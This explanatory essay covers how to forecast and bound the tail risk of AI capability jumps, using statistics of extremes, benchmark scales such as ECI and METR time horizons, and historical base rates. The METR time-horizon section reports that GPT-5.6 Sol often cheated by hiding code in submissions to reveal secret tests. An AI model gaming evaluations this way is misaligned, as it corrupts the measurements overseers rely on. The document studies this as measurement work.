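# Bounding the Tail Risk of AI Capability Jumps When No Upper Limit Is Known

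## What a capability jump is, and what it means to bound one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the leading large language models. A capability jump is a gain in frontier AI capability, over a stated period or between successive leading models, that is well above the gain expected from the earlier trend. Small jumps in single skills have already happened. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, instead of improving gradually as the models grew.

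Bounding a jump means stating how large it could be. Companies and governments need this estimate because they prepare safeguards for the models they expect, and a much stronger model may arrive before suitable safeguards are ready. Nobody has a reliable maximum, so forecasters work with probabilities of large jumps, which they describe using terms from statistics.

### Tails, quantiles and exceedance probabilities

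Suppose an index of AI capability has risen by about 15 points a year, and a forecaster assigns the following probabilities to next year's gain.

| Gain over the next year | Chance of a larger gain |
|---|---|
| 15 points | 50% |
| 22 points | 10% |
| 30 points | 2% |
| 45 points | 0.5% |

Each percentage is an exceedance probability, the chance that a quantity is larger than a stated value. Reading the table from right to left gives quantiles. The 98% quantile is 30 points, because the gain has a 98% chance of being at most 30 points. The tail is the part of the distribution covering rare, very large outcomes, here perhaps everything above 22 points.

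If the forecaster counts any gain above 30 points (twice the trend) as a jump, the chance of a jump is 2% in one year. Over five years, if the chance is the same each year and the years are independent, it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. A bound therefore needs to state the period it covers. The table also gives no maximum, so the gains in the last 0.5% could lie just above 45 points or at 400.

How much that matters depends on how quickly the tail falls off. Height has a thin tail. Our World in Data's *Human Height* gives an average of 178.4 cm for a sample of men from several rich regions, born between 1980 and 1994, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 7.59 cm. On a bell curve with those values, about 1 man in 450 is taller than 200 cm, 1 in 64,000 is taller than 210 cm and 1 in 47 million is taller than 220 cm. Going from 200 to 210 cm divides the chance by about 140, and going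 from 210 to 220 cm divides it by more than 700.

Even in this textbook case, a curve that fits nearly all the data can be badly wrong about the extremes. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the height of the tallest man on record as 272 cm. That is more than 12 standard deviations above the average, and a bell curve would make such a man practically impossible in any population that has ever lived.

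Survival at very old ages has an exponential tail, meaning that each additional year cuts the chance of surviving that long by the same factor. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, analysed validated records of people who lived past 105. They found that from about age 109, the chance of surviving another year is about one half, however old the person already is. The chance of living another 20 years is therefore about one in a million.

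City sizes have a heavy tail. They roughly follow a power law, in which each doubling of size cuts the chance that a city is at least that large by the same factor. With the exponent that Newman estimates for large US cities, there are about a twentieth as many cities above 500,000 people as above 50,000, and about a twentieth as many above five million as above 500,000. The largest US city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town, while the tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest.

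The same set of earthquakes has a roughly exponential tail in magnitude and a heavy tail in ground motion, because magnitude is a logarithmic measure of ground motion. Whether AI jumps are "heavy-tailed" likewise depends on the units used to measure them.

### No maximum, an unknown maximum, an infinite average

People discussing extreme risk often confuse three claims: that a quantity has no maximum, that it has an unknown maximum, and that its average is infinite.

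A quantity can have no maximum and still be very unlikely to take extreme values. Human lifespan may be an example. In *Human life is unlimited*, Rootzén and Zholud (2017) distinguish three cases by how the risk of death changes with age. If the risk climbs to infinity at some finite age, lifespan has a limit. If it levels off, lifespan has no limit, but very long lives stay rare. If it falls with age, extremely long lives become much more likely. Their data pointed to a constant risk after age 110, so they describe life as "unlimited, but short".

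Data on extreme human lifespans can rule out a low cap much more easily than they can establish that any cap exists. When Belzile and colleagues used everyone who died after age 105, their combined estimate of the cap was about 135 years. With deaths after 108 it rose to about 147, and with deaths after 110 it was above 180, if it was finite at all. The lower end of the 95% interval stayed near 130 throughout, but the interval eventually had no finite upper end.

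Earthquakes in a given region have a maximum magnitude because the faults that produce them are finite, but that maximum is hard to estimate. In *Distribution of Maximum Earthquake Magnitudes in Future Time Intervals*, Pisarenko, Sornette and Rodkin (2009) took the Japanese catalogue for 1923 to 2007, kept the earthquakes above a threshold, fitted a curve to them and calculated where the curve ends. Thresholds from 6.05 to 6.45, in steps of 0.1, gave maxima of 17.87, 9.43, 9.31, 9.11 and 10.20. The 17.87 came with the poorest fit, but raising the threshold by only 0.1 lowered the estimate to 9.43.

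Better data would not fully solve the problem. *Characterization of the tail of the distribution of earthquake magnitudes* (2008) reports a simulation with 500 artificial samples from a curve whose true maximum was 9.5. One sample gave an estimated maximum of 17.7, and about a third of the estimates fell outside 8.25 to 12.15.

An infinite average is a separate condition, which holds for a power law whose exponent is 2 or less. Newman estimates exponents below 2 for the sizes of wars and solar flares. Any actual list of wars still has a finite average, but it doesn't predict the average of the next list, because occasionally one enormous war raises the average sharply.

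A quantity can behave this way and still have a maximum. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) examines 565 conflicts over two millennia and finds a tail so heavy that the average number of deaths appears infinite. The true average is finite because no war can kill more people than are alive, and accounting for that cap gives a figure at least 1.5 times the average in the records. Very old age is the opposite case, since the data show no maximum but people who reach 110 live only about 1.4 more years on average. Infinite averages matter for AI mainly when someone multiplies the size of a jump by the damage it might do.

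### Why AI jumps have an unknown maximum

Like the size of an earthquake, the size of an AI capability jump over a stated period has some maximum. A year's gain, for example, uses chips, electricity, experiments and time, which are all finite. Knowing that a maximum exists helps very little. The Earth's size also limits earthquakes, but Pisarenko and colleagues expect a region's true maximum to lie well below that limit. A useful cap on AI would have to be much tighter than "finite". It could be a level ceiling, which capability cannot pass however long progress lasts, or a speed limit on how fast capability can rise.

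AI forecasters also have less data than seismologists for estimating a maximum. The Japanese study still had 6,497 earthquakes after removing aftershocks. The record for frontier AI is a short series of leading models over a few years, and only a few of the gains between them could count as jumps.

Those few cases also come from an unstable process, because the sources of AI progress have changed within the period of record. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting the model use more computing power for each answer. By contrast, strong earthquakes in the Japanese catalogue arrived at a roughly steady rate for decades, and Belzile and colleagues found no clear difference in survival past age 110 between earlier and later deaths.

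Even the current pace is uncertain. The same report gives a central estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the underlying studies are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. Over four years, twofold annual growth compounds to a factor of 16, and sixfold to about 1,300.

AI developers now also use AI tools to write training code, design hardware and generate training data. Bengio and colleagues warn that if each advance speeds up the next, decades of progress could happen in years. They add that researchers have very little evidence on how strong this feedback is, and that slow, large experiments might hold it back. Past gains came mostly from human researchers, so a curve that fits those gains may describe a process that is already ending.

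### What a forecaster can offer instead of a maximum

Seismologists who gave up on estimating the largest possible magnitude replaced it with quantities they could estimate. *New Approach to the Characterization of Mmax* proposes two: a high quantile of the largest earthquake magnitude in a window of stated length, and the probability that the largest earthquake in that window exceeds a fixed magnitude. When the threshold was varied in the Japanese data, the estimated maximum ranged from 9.11 to 17.87, while the 90% quantile for the next ten years ranged only from 8.24 to 8.73. Replacing the maximum with a quantile loses no information in principle, because the quantile approaches the maximum as the window lengthens and the percentage nears 100.

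But the stability comes from using 84 years of records to answer a question about ten years, as the Japanese study did. An AI forecaster who wants to estimate the gain exceeded in one year in a thousand has no comparable record, so the far end of her curve will depend mostly on her assumptions.

A forecaster should state her assumptions along with the curve of exceedance probabilities. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that supplies one point on such a curve. Participants estimated the probability that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. For scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the figure is 18%, more than double the superforecasters'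 unconditional answer. The most useful part of the forecast is how much the 8% depends on research automation.

The forecaster's last deliverable is a list, written in advance, of signs that would overturn the curve. In the illustration above, the forecaster might assume that human researchers still set the pace of progress, and commit to discarding the curve if the index gains 12 points in one quarter. Bengio and colleagues suggest watching results on real-world tasks, the rate of algorithmic innovation, and whether qualitatively new abilities appear.

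### The objection that the probabilities have no basis

Some critics think that numbers of this kind should not reach policymakers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case about probabilities of human extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by deriving it from a theory, as astronomers do when they combine data on thousands of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the frequency of large ones. Extinction by AI has no similar past events to count, and no comparable theory covers technology and its governance, so they conclude that forecasters are guessing.

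The guesses also differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the upper quartile of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, even though participants had spent part of the months-long tournament trying to persuade one another.

A good track record cannot settle whose estimates of rare risks are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Telling them apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another. Someone who systematically exaggerates rare risks can therefore keep an excellent track record for a lifetime. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that people cannot conceive of all the relevant events in frontier AI, let alone attach probabilities to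 them.

Capability jumps are easier to forecast than extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results, because these are not unique events and forecasters can demonstrate skill at them. Each year, a jump on a defined scale either happens or doesn't, and past gains provide a limited reference class. Their argument about scoring still holds for very unlikely jumps. Experience could support an estimate of 10% a year within a few decades, but never one of 1 in 10,000.

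The usual reply is that decisions imply a probability anyway. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion if a jump above 30 points came within the year. On average it pays for itself if the chance of the jump exceeds 1%. An official who weighs average costs and declines to buy it is acting as though the chance were below 1%, even if she never states a number.

This reply is limited, because the official's decision shows only which side of 1% she is on, not whether she has good grounds to be there. Such decisions also often don't require a precise estimate. Risk analysts can state a range instead, and *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains how to give one meaning: a chance between 25% and 50% lies between the chance of two heads in two coin flips and the chance of a head in one flip. A range of 2% to 5% is enough to decide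 on the safeguard, because all of it is above 1%. A range of 0.5% to 4% includes 1%, so the official would need some other ground for deciding.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI development, and they favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied below their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that a policy should also hold up if the risk is high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that defence planners prepare for plausible and consequential contingencies without waiting for agreement on their probabilities. But deciding which contingencies are plausible is already a rough judgement of probability, so this kind of planning still depends on estimating risk. The difficulty of making such estimates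 is a good reason to distrust a single number given without reasoning, but a much weaker reason to reject a range that is published with its reasoning and can be publicly shown to be wrong.

The forecaster first chooses a scale, then estimates the tail from past jumps, from experts and from models of AI-driven research. She next tests whether any ceiling or speed limit can truncate the tail, and writes scenarios for what the numbers leave out. Decision-makers can then set their safety margins, which they must revisit whenever events exceed the stated bound.

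## Choosing the scale on which a jump is measured

The forecaster from earlier gives a 2% chance that an AI index gains more than 30 points in a year. Whether her tail counts as thin or heavy depends partly on the unit she reports it in. Suppose her index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Another common scale is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives the rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success.

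The illustrative table uses that rule to convert her forecast. The last column assumes that today's best model scores 50% on a benchmark and that a normal year's gain raises the score to 88%.

| Chance of a larger gain | ECI points gained | Horizon multiplied by | Benchmark score after the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 8 | 88% |
| 10% | 22 | 21 | 95% |
| 2% | 30 | 64 | 98.2% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 512 | 99.8% |

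The rarest outcome is three times a normal year's gain when measured in ECI points and 64 times when measured by horizon. On the benchmark, it adds 50 percentage points, compared with 38 in a normal year.

Between the last two rows, 15 more ECI points cut the chance by a factor of four. If that pattern continues, her tail in ECI points is exponential, and the average gain in years that exceed 30 points is about 41. The same 15 points multiply the horizon by eight, so the chance falls by a factor of four each time the horizon factor grows eightfold. That is a power law with an exponent of about 1.67 in the form Newman uses, which is low enough to make the average horizon factor infinite. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so the tail on that scale is bounded.

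The definition of a jump also depends on the scale. In ECI points, her threshold of twice the trend gives a 2% chance of a jump. In horizon, the trend is an eightfold gain, so twice the trend is a sixteenfold gain. That corresponds to only 20 ECI points, and she puts the chance of exceeding it at more than 10%.

### Benchmark percentages

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the like-for-like version, as ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

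The same model also scored 99.9% because of a different harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the Standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, but never below 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness.

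Press reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the comparable gain was from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect on Sol, with no new model involved.

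Percentages also leave out cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded GPT-6 Astra in November. The new model scored 5.2 percentage points higher on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. An index of capability per dollar would have shown a much larger change.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

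ECI reduces the problem of a fixed maximum score by combining tests of different difficulty. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark equals σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Epoch fits C, D and α to the scores of many models on many benchmarks. With α = 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. The zero and the size of a point are conventions. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that GPT-5 had an ECI of 2.7 until Epoch rescaled the index, and now has 150.

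GPT-5 held the index's record at 150 in August 2025. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026 (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). That gain is about 15 points a year, within the usual range of 14 to 16. At that pace, the index would gain about 7.5 points in the half-year in which the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.50% to 62.7%.

A model's ARC-AGI-3 score can rise from 0.50% to 62.7% with a gain of only 7.5 ECI points if the benchmark is steep enough. In Epoch's formula, the first score lies 5.3 log-odds units below the benchmark's difficulty and the second lies 0.5 above it, so the benchmark's slope, α, would have to be about 0.8 per point. On a benchmark that steep, scores go from 10% to 90% in under six points, or four to five months of ordinary progress. The calculation is rough because ARC-AGI-3 grades how few actions a model needs as well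 as whether it finishes. Models may also have made a real jump on this kind of puzzle that barely moved an index averaged over many skills. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change". We can't tell which explanation is right from these two series alone.

The averaging matters in other fields too. Lee gives Astra 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Astra's two scores differ by six points, which is almost five months of progress at the usual pace.

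Lewis's deeper objection is that the S-shaped curve itself sets the distances between models. Other curves fit benchmark data about as well, although swapping them mostly changes small gaps. The larger problem is the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Researchers design new benchmarks to separate current models. If each new test covers a narrower range of ability, a real slowdown could look like steady progress, and widening ranges could hide an acceleration. Without the assumption of a shared shape, the data show which model is better but not the size of the gap, which a tail estimate requires.

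Comparing scales can show whether an apparent jump depends on the measure used. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted curves to four measures and found a speed-up in ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and a mathematics index. It found none in WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that the results differ because developers have concentrated on tasks that software can grade automatically. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the speed-up in the other measures.

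### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success against human time.

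Lewis argues that the horizon and ECI graphs show essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis. Treating hours as amounts of capability leads to odd conclusions. METR estimated a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months later. If hours were amounts of capability, that one step would have been larger than all AI progress before it.

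GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much depends on the scoring rule. METR (2026) found that the model often cheated, for instance by hiding code in intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. METR calculated its 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
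| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a time horizon of 11.3 hours is roughly level with Opus 4.6, while 270 hours would be an order of magnitude higher. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original trend. At that rate, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals about a year and a half of progress. METR calls none of its three estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond its rivals.

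The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons is more robust than the estimated horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the spread between individuals, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress. The doubling time could also change if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

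Benchmark scores don't directly measure performance on real work. Naam compares the 80% time horizons implied by ECI scores with agents' success on research tasks inside two developers. He puts the real horizons at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The gap is partly because METR times people who are new to a task, whereas an expert in the field may need a tenth of the time.

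### How the same progress can be linear and exponential

The philosopher Toby Ord gives the general argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper mainly about how quickly AI systems could build better successors. He starts from chess, where the standard rating, Elo, is the logarithm of a player's strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Observers call the progress of chess programs linear because the programs gain Elo points at a roughly steady rate on this logarithmic scale.

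On the usual chess rating scale, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year. Its odds of winning are 10 to 1 after four years and 1,000 to 1 after twelve, which is exponential growth. Over the same period its winning percentage, leaving out draws, rises from 50% to 91% to 99.9%, levelling off near 100%. Ord doubts there is always a fact about which measure is the natural one.

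He also identifies something that survives a change of scale. Whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the measure, because the logarithm of a fast-growing quantity can grow slowly. Whether growth heads to infinity by a fixed date does not depend on it, provided that both measures can rise without limit. Reliability cannot, since it ends at 100%. Suppose, for illustration, that a system makes mistakes at a constant rate:

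| Chance of a mistake in each hour | Hours free of mistakes | Average time between mistakes | Length of task finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 1% | 99% | 100 hours | 69 hours |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 1,000 hours | 693 hours |

From each row to the next, the two durations grow about tenfold, while reliability rises by nine percentage points and then by 0.9. If the error rate instead fell from 10% by two points every quarter, the average time between mistakes would be 10, 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50 hours, and would become infinite after 15 months. The same trend would look like accelerating growth to a forecaster who tracked only hours, and like a straight line to zero to one who tracked error rates.

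Ord calls METR's horizon "somewhat like" this measure. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR tests, but it might still be poor at learning from few examples or at creative work. So a heavy tail in hours does not by itself imply a heavy tail in general ability.

### Effective compute and years of progress

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. It has a true zero, and "ten times as much" means the same thing at every level. But software efficiency is hard to measure. If a developer triples its physical compute in a year, its effective compute grows ninefold under Bengio and colleagues' central estimate of algorithmic progress, and anywhere from sixfold to eighteenfold across their reported range.

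Effective compute also measures inputs. Ord thinks that a system with unlimited effective compute might still fail where nobody has a clean way to grade its answers. METR's November tests give this view some support. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. An enormous jump in effective compute could therefore bring only a modest gain in some fields. Ord also points out that counting efficiency alone may understate what is possible, because AI systems could put research effort into becoming more intelligent as well as more efficient.

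A jump measured in years of progress at a reference pace is easier to explain to a policymaker. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* uses this scale when it describes many years of progress at the current rate happening in months. The scale also puts jumps on different metrics in the same unit. In the first table, 45 ECI points are three years at 15 points a year, and a 512-fold horizon is nine doublings, which also take three years at four months each. This agreement depends on extending the ECI trend as a straight line and the horizon trend as an exponential, since a jump goes beyond anything in the record.

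Whether a gain counts as a jump also depends on the reference period chosen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. If the earlier pace was 15 ECI points a year, a gain of 30 points in one year would be a jump by that standard, since it equals two years of progress, but ordinary at the doubled pace.

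Outsiders can check little of that finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. They also see only released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the public record alone fits a single step followed by an unchanged pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

The choice of unit can also go unstated. The forecasters who estimated the chance of two years bringing as much progress as 2018 to 2024 had to choose a way to compare the two gains. Measured in hours, the best time horizon grew more in 2025 alone than in those six years. Some of the forecasters' disagreement may come from using different measures of progress.

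### Tests that run out

Statisticians call a measurement censored when it shows only that the true value is at least a certain size. A saturated test, on which scores are at or near the maximum, produces censored measurements, so it cannot show a large jump. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as saturating three tests, scoring 98% on the very hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench.

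The corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 problems. A model that fails one such problem in 15 still has about a one-in-twenty chance of solving them all, while a model that fails one in 10,000 will almost always solve them all. Both can get full marks, although their error rates differ by a factor of more than 600.

Time horizons have the same weakness. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and METR does not trust its estimates above 16 hours. Suppose three successive models have true horizons of 8, 16 and 64 hours. An analyst who records the last as 16 misses a fourfold increase, and a tail fitted to such records will be too thin. She should record it as "at least 16", which prevents that error but doesn't show how far above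 16 it was.

Tests hard enough to challenge a model are usually built after the model itself. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* notes that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for much later models, because tests hard enough to challenge them don't exist yet. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

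### Choosing a scale

A scale for bounding jumps should have no built-in top, or at least one far above current scores. The GDPx test, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November, covers long tasks in 11 fields, and the best model completed only 12% of them, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. But every model scored zero in law, and a zero is censored just as a perfect score is, because models close to success get the same mark as models far from it.

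To keep results comparable over time, evaluators must also test old and new models with the same harness, tasks and rule on cheating. When METR changed its tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 existing models so that a change in the test would not be mistaken for a change in AI capability. GDPx needs the same precaution because SemiAnalysis plans to update it every three to six months.

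The unit used to measure a jump should depend on the harm or decision at issue. Suppose an AI agent attempts a 100-step cyberattack in which any mistake ends the attempt. With an error rate of 10% per step, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 1% it succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 0.1% about 90%. Because fractions of a percentage point matter here, a horizon or an error rate is more informative than a benchmark score near 100%. Lewis suggests that for scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero might be transformative, and further reliability might matter less.

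Success on real research tasks is a more relevant measure if the worry is AI speeding up its own development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These are the company's own estimates and, as percentages, are again capped at 100%, but they are far from that limit.

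Finally, a forecaster should report the tail on two scales that can diverge. ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon follow each other too closely to be a good pair. ECI and the success rate on four-to-eight-hour research tasks would be better. If ECI gained 30 points in a year while that success rate stayed near 35%, the forecaster would record a jump in test performance but no sign yet of one in AI research.

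## Estimating the tail from past jumps

Frontier AI has such a short record that forecasters often look to older technologies for a base rate, the frequency of an event among comparable past cases. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) searched for inventions that had pushed some measure of progress far above its earlier trend.

### How often other technologies have jumped

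The researchers measured each jump by how many years earlier it arrived than it would have if the earlier trend had continued. In their example, a quantity that has been growing by two units a year stands at 600 units, then reaches 800 five years later. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken 100 years, so the result came 95 years early. They counted anything at least ten years early as a discontinuity and anything at least 100 years early as a large one. They called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it.

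| Measure, across 38 trends | Result |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one discontinuity of any kind | 20 (53%) |
| Trends with at least one large, robust discontinuity | 12 (32%) |
| New data points that were large, robust discontinuities | 1.4% on average |
| Large, robust discontinuities per trend per year | 0.001 on average |
| Share of a trend's total progress that came from them | 14% on average |

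All the large, robust cases came from only ten events. The most extreme was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure.

These percentages are too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that they expected to contain jumps. AI Impacts calls the result a loose upper bound. One of the investigators explained in a comment on *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, that 32% of the trends with usable data passed the final tests, and that the team had already discarded many technologies by then. The study included eight technologies from the post's list. The post rated nearly all of them as plausible big discontinuities, but the study's measurements confirmed only three.

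Jumps were also much more common on some kinds of measure than others. Of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, 13 had a discontinuity and 11 had a large one. Of six trends that came closer to what the product was for, such as cotton ginned per person per day, two had a discontinuity and none had a large one. If AI follows the same pattern, narrow benchmarks should jump more often than a broad index such as ECI. The study's two AI trends, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, had no discontinuity of even ten years.

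These figures are hard to turn into a yearly probability for AI. At 0.001 per trend per year, the chance of a large, robust discontinuity next year is 0.1%. But leading AI models have set about seven ECI records a year, and at 1.4% per new data point the chance is about 9%. The forecaster has to decide whether jumps depend on elapsed time or on the number of attempts to set a record. The definition of a large discontinuity also fits ECI poorly, since 100 years of progress at its usual pace would be 1,500 points.

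### From a base rate to an assumption of continuity

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind uses this history to support the assumption of "approximate continuity" in its safety plan. Under this assumption, general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. The assumption doesn't cover progress over calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research, research effort could multiply within months, and capabilities could jump in that time while still following their trend relative to research effort.

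Suppose that ECI gains 15 points whenever effective compute grows ninefold, which normally takes a year. If automated research made effective compute grow 100-fold in a year, ECI would gain about 31 points. DeepMind would see no break in the relationship between inputs and capability, but the forecaster, who counts any yearly gain above 30 points as a jump, would record one. So even if the company's assumption is right, it doesn't limit how much ECI can gain in a year.

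DeepMind's argument from base rates also gives a reason why jumps should be rare in fields that attract a lot of effort. Thousands of researchers work on many separate problems, and a breakthrough on one adds only modestly to overall progress. If ten equal lines of work contribute to a year's gain and one triples its contribution, the gain rises by a fifth. If progress needs all ten lines at once, the slowest one limits it. Researchers also tend to find the easy improvements first. DeepMind accepts that this reasoning could fail if an entirely new approach replaced the present one.

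The company's direct evidence comes from studies of how scores change with training compute. One study predicted scores on broad benchmarks after a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Those predictions were loose, since 20 points is about half of a normal year's gain in the earlier benchmark illustration. Another study was much more accurate, predicting the average error rate on 17 tasks to within one percentage point from models trained with a twentieth of the compute.

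Progress on individual tasks is less smooth. Researchers call abilities "emergent" when they are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Most reported cases involve gains of less than 50 percentage points, and DeepMind found only a few in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% in one step. Its two examples were GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a deliberately awkward reasoning task, and both jumps came with roughly ten times more training compute. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra is larger than most reported gains, but the final score is still below 90%.

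Some researchers argue that emergence is mostly an artefact of scoring, because marking answers right or wrong hides gradual improvement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* persuasively replies that people who deploy a model usually care whether the whole answer is right, and that analysts tend to find a measure that shows smooth improvement only after the jump has surprised them.

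DeepMind can tolerate jumps that are small, rare and confined to one skill, because weakness in other skills should still stop a model from carrying out a complex plan. It worries more that someone outside the company might find a new way to get more capability out of a model the public already uses. Many users could then gain a capability at once, before anyone had tested its safety. This could happen even if capabilities scale smoothly with compute.

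### The trend that a jump departs from

Any count of jumps depends on which trend the analyst extends. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Against an exponential trend in the size of British warships, it came about 400 years early. But those warships had grown more like a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date, and against that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the hyperbola implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s. But it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern on many measures.

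Epoch AI tested eight curves on AI progress, including a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test. On the three measures that showed a speed-up, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch could not determine how fast progress is now growing.

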